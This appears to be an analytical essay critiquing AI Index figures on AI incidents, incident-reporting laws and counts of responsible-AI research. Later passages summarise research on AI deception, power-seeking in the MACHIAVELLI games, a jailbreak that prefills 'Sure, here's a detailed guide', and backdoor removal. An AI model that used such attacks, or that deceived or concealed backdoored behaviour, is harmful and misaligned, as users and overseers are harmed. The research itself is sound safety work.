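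The 2024 chapter's best-known example, sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift, can't be among the 123 incidents counted for 2023, because the images appeared in January 2024. Reuel's highlights mention the images, which received more than 45 million views in 17 hours, directly after the 2023 figure.

### What companies and the OECD count

Company surveys should be a useful check on the incident count, since companies may know about incidents that never reached a newspaper, but the two surveys in the 2025 chapter give very different results. In the McKinsey survey, 8% of respondents said their organisation had experienced an AI incident in the past year. In the Accenture survey, 56% reported adversarial attacks (deliberate attempts to make an AI system fail) over the past two years, 55% privacy violations, 51% unintended decisions, 47% model bias and 46% performance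 failures.

Some of the gap comes from differences in the survey questions. McKinsey used the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which requires actual harm, such as injury, a breach of rights or damage to property. A company that fought off an attack could truthfully answer no to McKinsey and yes to Accenture. Accenture also asked about a longer period and surveyed only companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

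These differences seem unlikely to explain all of it. Perhaps the Accenture percentages describe only companies that had had an incident. Reuel writes of "respondents" without saying whether that means all 1,500 companies. Until that is clear, the survey can't be taken to show that half of large companies suffer such incidents.

The share of organisations in McKinsey's survey that had an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, although the AIID's total rose by more than half in 2025. Stanford HAI nevertheless describes incidents at the surveyed organisations as increasing, because the share of affected organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The share with ten or more fell from 11% to 8%. These changes are weak evidence because 8% of the 759 respondents in 2024 is only about 60 organisations.

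The OECD runs its own AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. At that average, the monitor would record about 3,900 incidents a year, nearly eleven times the AIID's total for 2025. The AIID's editors check each case by hand, so its records are better but its coverage is slower and narrower.

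Stanford HAI notes that both series show a sharp increase. Their agreement suggests that the AIID's increase doesn't just reflect how much time Atherton and the rest of its small staff had to spare, because the other series is compiled by machine. But both series draw on the news, so a surge of press interest would raise both counts.

### How others quoted the figure

Those who quoted the count usually kept the word "reported". Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republished the Index's series with the warnings about media sources, undercounting and revised totals. It also copied Reuel's description of the AIID as tracking "ethical misuse", which doesn't fit incidents such as car crashes. The 2026 update, *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), refers instead to cases in which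 AI caused or nearly caused harm.

Wanyoike (2025) kept both "reported" and "near-harms" in *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024*, a graphic in Kenya's *Star* newspaper, but took the rise to 233 as a sign of growing problems with deploying AI safely. He linked the risks to AI's growing role in daily life, but more reporting could produce the same rise. He made a more serious error in a second graphic that day, *AI-related types of incidents reported by organizations in the past two years* (2025). After giving the Accenture percentages, he wrote that the AIID "tracks these issues", which confuses an anonymous survey with a public database.

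The security consultancy RockCyber also quoted the 56.4% and 362 figures, but more carefully than the Index's own highlights did. It told readers that the number itself was the least interesting part and that a higher total doesn't mean that any particular risk is higher.

The clearest change in wording came in January 2026. In *TIME*, Booth (2026) wrote that "reports of AI-related incidents" had risen 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and explained that the database collects media reports. The next day an AI news site ran *AI-Driven Harm Reports Surge 50% as Deepfake Incidents Eclipse Traditional Failures* (2026). Its headline described the reports as reports of harm, although the database also includes near misses and unproven allegations. TechRound likewise opened its article on the Cybernews count by saying that "AI related harm" had reached a new level, but it noted that these were recorded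 cases and that the real scale was probably larger.

### Reporting laws in late 2026

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting and citizen reporting, in which journalists, watchdogs and the public report incidents. The AIID is a form of citizen reporting. Voluntary schemes are newer. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes a site that the non-profit MITRE launched in April 2025, where companies can confidentially share attacks on their AI systems.

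Mandatory reporting could supply details about the causes of incidents that newspapers can't. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases hold mostly high-level information, enough to sort incidents into broad types but not to find their causes. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a draft of the accompanying code of practice called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Paeth and colleagues caution that gaps would remain even with mandatory reporting, because a company may not have kept the relevant logs.

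California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

The main criticism of these laws is that their thresholds are too high. SB 53 covers catastrophic harm, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals or tampers with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The four cases in the 2025 chapter, including the suicide, probably wouldn't qualify. The laws also don't apply to the shop that installs a faulty face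 scanner, because they cover developers of frontier models.

The high threshold has a reasonable defence, since the legislators were aiming at disasters and a low one could overwhelm a small state office with reports of scam videos that the model's developer may never have heard about. SB 53 also covers one kind of warning sign that requires no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But safety investigators in other fields learn a great deal from ordinary accidents and near misses, and California and New York will learn little more about these from developers than they can already read in the news.

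## How much research on transparency, security and safety did the chapters count?

The chapters measure academic interest in responsible AI by counting papers at six conferences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the main machine learning conferences, and AAAI covers AI more broadly. FAccT specialises in fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES in AI ethics and society. The total rose from 992 papers in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024, an increase of 28.8%.

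The Index team used its keyword search and hand check to sort the papers into the four dimensions, and Reuel notes in her 2025 appendix that one paper could count in several categories. Stanford HAI's 2026 chapter continues the series and supplies the last column here:

| Category | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | 89 | 231 | 393 | 355 | 405 |
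| Security and safety | 162 | 285 | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | 57 | 169 | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Privacy and data governance | 39 | 92 | 213 | 186 | 248 |
| Sum of the categories | 347 | 777 | 1,094 | 1,470 | 1,756 |
| Papers, each counted once | 329 | 696 | 992 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

The number of papers on security and safety rose by 245 in 2024 and the number on fairness rose by 196, so both nearly doubled. Transparency papers fell by 38 and privacy papers by 27. Reuel gives the fall in privacy papers as 14.5%, but a drop from 213 to 186 is 12.7%. She seems to have divided by the 2024 figure instead of the 2023 one.

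The category counts for 2024 add up to 192 more than the number of papers, so at most 192 papers (15%) belonged to more than one category. In 2019, at most 18 of 329 papers (about 5%) did. Either more papers now span several topics or the people checking them now assign categories more generously.

Security and safety is the largest category, but it has grown the least proportionally since 2019. It roughly quadrupled by 2025, while fairness papers increased eightfold. Stanford HAI nevertheless describes security and safety as the fastest growing area because of a 23% rise in 2025, although privacy papers rose 33% that year.

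### What the search finds and misses

In 2024 Reuel called these papers "submissions". In 2025 she called the same figures for 2023 "accepted" papers, but used "submissions" again in her passages on transparency and security. The difference is large because NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accept only 20% to 30% of submissions, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an independent count posted on the forum LessWrong.

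The papers counted were almost certainly accepted ones. Reuel gives responsible AI's share at FAccT as 69% and describes this as accepted papers relative to total submissions. Taken literally, that would mean FAccT accepted at least 69% of submissions. The figure makes much more sense as a share of accepted papers, which is how Stanford HAI describes the shares in 2026. Anyone who took the 2024 chapter literally would therefore have greatly underestimated how many papers researchers were writing.

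The keywords are a bigger problem. The 15 terms for security include "attacks", "fraud detection" and "forensic analysis", but not "jailbreak", "deception" or "alignment", the usual name for work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. The search still finds many alignment papers because they contain a listed word such as "safety", but the hand check can't recover the ones it misses, since it only removes bad matches.

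Some of the terms also put papers in unexpected categories. A paper on a bank's fraud detector can count as security research, although the detector uses AI for security rather than making AI secure. "Interpretability", the study of what happens inside a model, counts as transparency, although many people work on it to make AI safer and it is the largest area of safety research in the LessWrong count. "Audits" is a security keyword while "audit" and "auditing" are transparency keywords, so a paper on a single topic can fall into two categories. The appendix doesn't say whether the team searched titles, abstracts or full texts, or how many matches the checkers threw out.

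The count also misses work published elsewhere. Reuel warns in a footnote that the privacy figures are probably too low, because some researchers publish at specialised venues such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. She applies the warning only to privacy, but it should apply to security too, since the symposium covers both. The count also leaves out conferences on language processing and the reports that AI companies publish themselves.

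### More interest or bigger conferences?

In 2024, responsible AI's share of papers fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. Shares are more informative than totals because a conference that doubles in size will probably publish about twice as many fairness papers even if researchers are no more interested in fairness.

This is odd, because the two conferences cover much the same field. Reuel's charts show that transparency papers at NeurIPS fell from 183 to 83 and privacy papers from 160 to 71, while both categories grew at the other five conferences combined. The declines in the table come entirely from NeurIPS. Security and safety papers there went from 152 in 2022 to 88 in 2023 and 177 in 2024. Researchers' interests rarely change that quickly, so part of these swings may come from how the team searched or sorted the papers.

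By 2025 the share was close to 8% at all four general conferences. Stanford HAI describes it as flat since 2019, which leaves out the changes at NeurIPS and ICML, and notes that AAAI's share fell from about 13% to 8% in a single year. The number of responsible AI papers rose 19% but their share did not rise, so they grew only as fast as the conferences, or slightly slower.

This weakens the claim in Reuel's last highlight of 2025 that the upward trend shows "the growing importance of RAI [responsible AI] within the AI research community". More people are certainly doing this work, but judging whether it has become more important relative to other AI research requires looking at shares, and the evidence from the 2024 shares is mixed.

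The country figures call for even more caution. For 2024, the 2025 chapter counts 669 papers from the United States and 268 from China. The 2026 chapter raises those counts to 788 and 322, although its overall total for 2024 is the same. For 2025, it reports 812 papers from China and only 394 from the United States. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's overall lead in AI publications. It is hard to believe that American output halved in a year when the total grew by a fifth, and a change in how the team assigned papers to countries seems at least as likely.

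### Other counts of safety research

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) searches a much larger body of research. In *How we define AI safety tools*, ETO says it had to write its own definition of AI safety research because the field has no main journal or accepted standard for what belongs in it. ETO's current data cover English-language research from 2019 to 2024, according to *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

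ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of roughly 56,000. The Index counted 1,627 security and safety papers over the same six years. ETO's count is about 35 times as large, partly because it covers far more than the Index's six conferences and partly because ETO defines the field differently.

The Index's sample also leans heavily towards the two largest AI powers. The United States accounts for 3,158 of its responsible AI papers from 2019 to 2024 (71%), and China for 1,100 (25%). In ETO's data, China's share is 12%, and Chinese safety research grew by 365% over the period, compared with 66% for American research. China may well overtake the United States, but these figures don't show that it has suddenly done so.

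The sources disagree about when the growth happened. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes an especially big jump in 2023, when the Index's security and safety count fell slightly. In the LessWrong count, safety's share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, which fits the Index better. But that count also shows safety papers at three conferences increasing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, whereas the Index's category only quadrupled between 2019 and 2025. The most likely explanation is that the Index's keywords already matched a good deal of ordinary security research in 2019, before most of today's safety research existed.

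The sources agree that the field is small. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* calls it "a drop in the bucket" of AI research. Semafor's April 2024 article *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* puts it at 2% of AI research worldwide, and at 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021. The Index's figures imply a similar share. Security and safety papers were about two fifths of its 2025 total, and two fifths of an 8% share is roughly 3%.

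Semafor used ETO's figure to argue that people talk about safety more than they research it. Stanford HAI repeats the Index's own counts in the 2026 chapter as a signal of where responsible AI is heading, again with the caveat that six conferences don't represent all research on the subject. Reuel included that caveat in the body of the 2025 chapter but not in the highlight.

### Present harms and extreme risks

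The "security and safety" category includes work by researchers with very different concerns, and the chapter as a whole covers an even wider range. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Many researchers in AI safety worry more about what far more capable systems might do, including causing human extinction.

In 2024, Reuel made the argument over present and existential risks her seventh highlight, headed "Extreme AI risks are difficult to analyze". She writes that it has become hard to tell which claims have a scientific basis and should inform policy, and that the difficulty is greater because present risks are tangible and existential ones theoretical.

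The body of the chapter is more balanced. Reuel points out there that nobody can guarantee that extreme risks will never materialise, and concludes that present risks need addressing and future ones need monitoring. This recommendation still gives future risks somewhat less priority, but someone who read only the highlights would miss it.

Neither passage contains data. Reuel links to articles and open letters from both camps. These include the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and a *Scientific American* article that urges people to focus on AI's real harms.

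Researchers who stress present harms would accept Reuel's contrast. A wrongful arrest happens to a particular person on a particular date, and someone can sue the police department. These researchers would add that time and money spent on hypothetical disasters can't be used to help that person, and that talk of all-powerful machines makes the companies' products sound more impressive than they are.

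Those who stress extreme risks answer that no catastrophe is tangible before it happens, and that waiting for proof is a bad policy if the first clear proof would be the disaster itself. They also object to the word "theoretical", because researchers can test today's models for early signs of dangerous behaviour.

Reuel's 2024 chapter includes one such test, MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenarios. Its makers use it to measure how often AI agents seek power, deceive others or cause harm. They found a trade-off between scoring well and behaving ethically, though they could reduce it. "Theoretical" was too strong a word even in 2024, and developers such as OpenAI and xAI have since published tests of whether their models deceive people. Lying in a game is still far from threatening humanity, and people who doubt the extreme scenarios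 are right to ask about the steps in between.

No highlight in 2025 covers the debate, but the chapter features alignment research under security and safety. In one study, researchers found that safety training often affects only the first few words of a model's answer. If an attacker gets the model to begin with "Sure, here's a detailed guide", it is far more likely to continue with something harmful. Six steps of additional training raised the rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 87.9%. The researchers' remedies, which included training the model to recover after a harmful opening, cut the success rate of attacks to 2.8% in some cases.

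The other study is about the problem that training can teach a model to hide bad behaviour instead of teaching it to stop behaving badly. The researchers used targeted latent adversarial training, which exposes a model's weaknesses while it is still learning. This removed backdoors (bad behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger) even when the researchers didn't know the trigger. The result is directly relevant to the fear that a capable model could behave well until it matters, but Reuel discusses the work only as a practical gain in security and doesn't connect it to the argument she described a year earlier.

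### How far apart are the two communities?

Putting ethics and safety under one heading is useful because a buyer of an AI system, such as a hospital, needs it to be both fair and secure, regardless of which academics worked on each property. The disadvantage is that the Index's categories don't correspond to the AI ethics and AI safety research communities. The 521 security and safety papers of 2024 can include work on fraud, hacking and extreme risks, so comparing them with the 408 fairness papers doesn't show whether AI safety is attracting more research than AI ethics.

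*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines the safety and ethics research communities directly, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing. More than 80% of collaborations were within one community. About 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two, and removing even a few of these papers or their authors made the network much more segregated. The communities were this separate even though their subject matter overlapped heavily.

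The 80% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If people chose co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would stay within one field when the two fields were equal in size, and 68% would when one was four times as large as the other. The concentration of links in so few papers is better evidence of a divide, but co-authorship is a narrow measure because researchers can read and use each other's work without writing a paper together.

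*On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), a book chapter, traces the perceived conflict between the two fields to the idea that they compete for a fixed pool of attention and resources. It argues that this perception comes mostly from misunderstandings, and that the two sides would do better to work together against those who want to speed up AI.

The Index's figures give this view modest support. Fairness and security papers both nearly doubled in 2024 and grew again in 2025, which would be surprising if each field could grow only at the other's expense. But paper counts don't measure competition for money or political attention, which could be fierce even while both fields publish more.

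Some of the conflict is also technical. Stanford HAI's last highlight in 2026 is that training a model to improve on one dimension of responsible AI often makes it worse on another. One of its examples is privacy measures that reduce fairness. Researchers who work only on privacy or only on fairness could easily miss the damage they do to the other.
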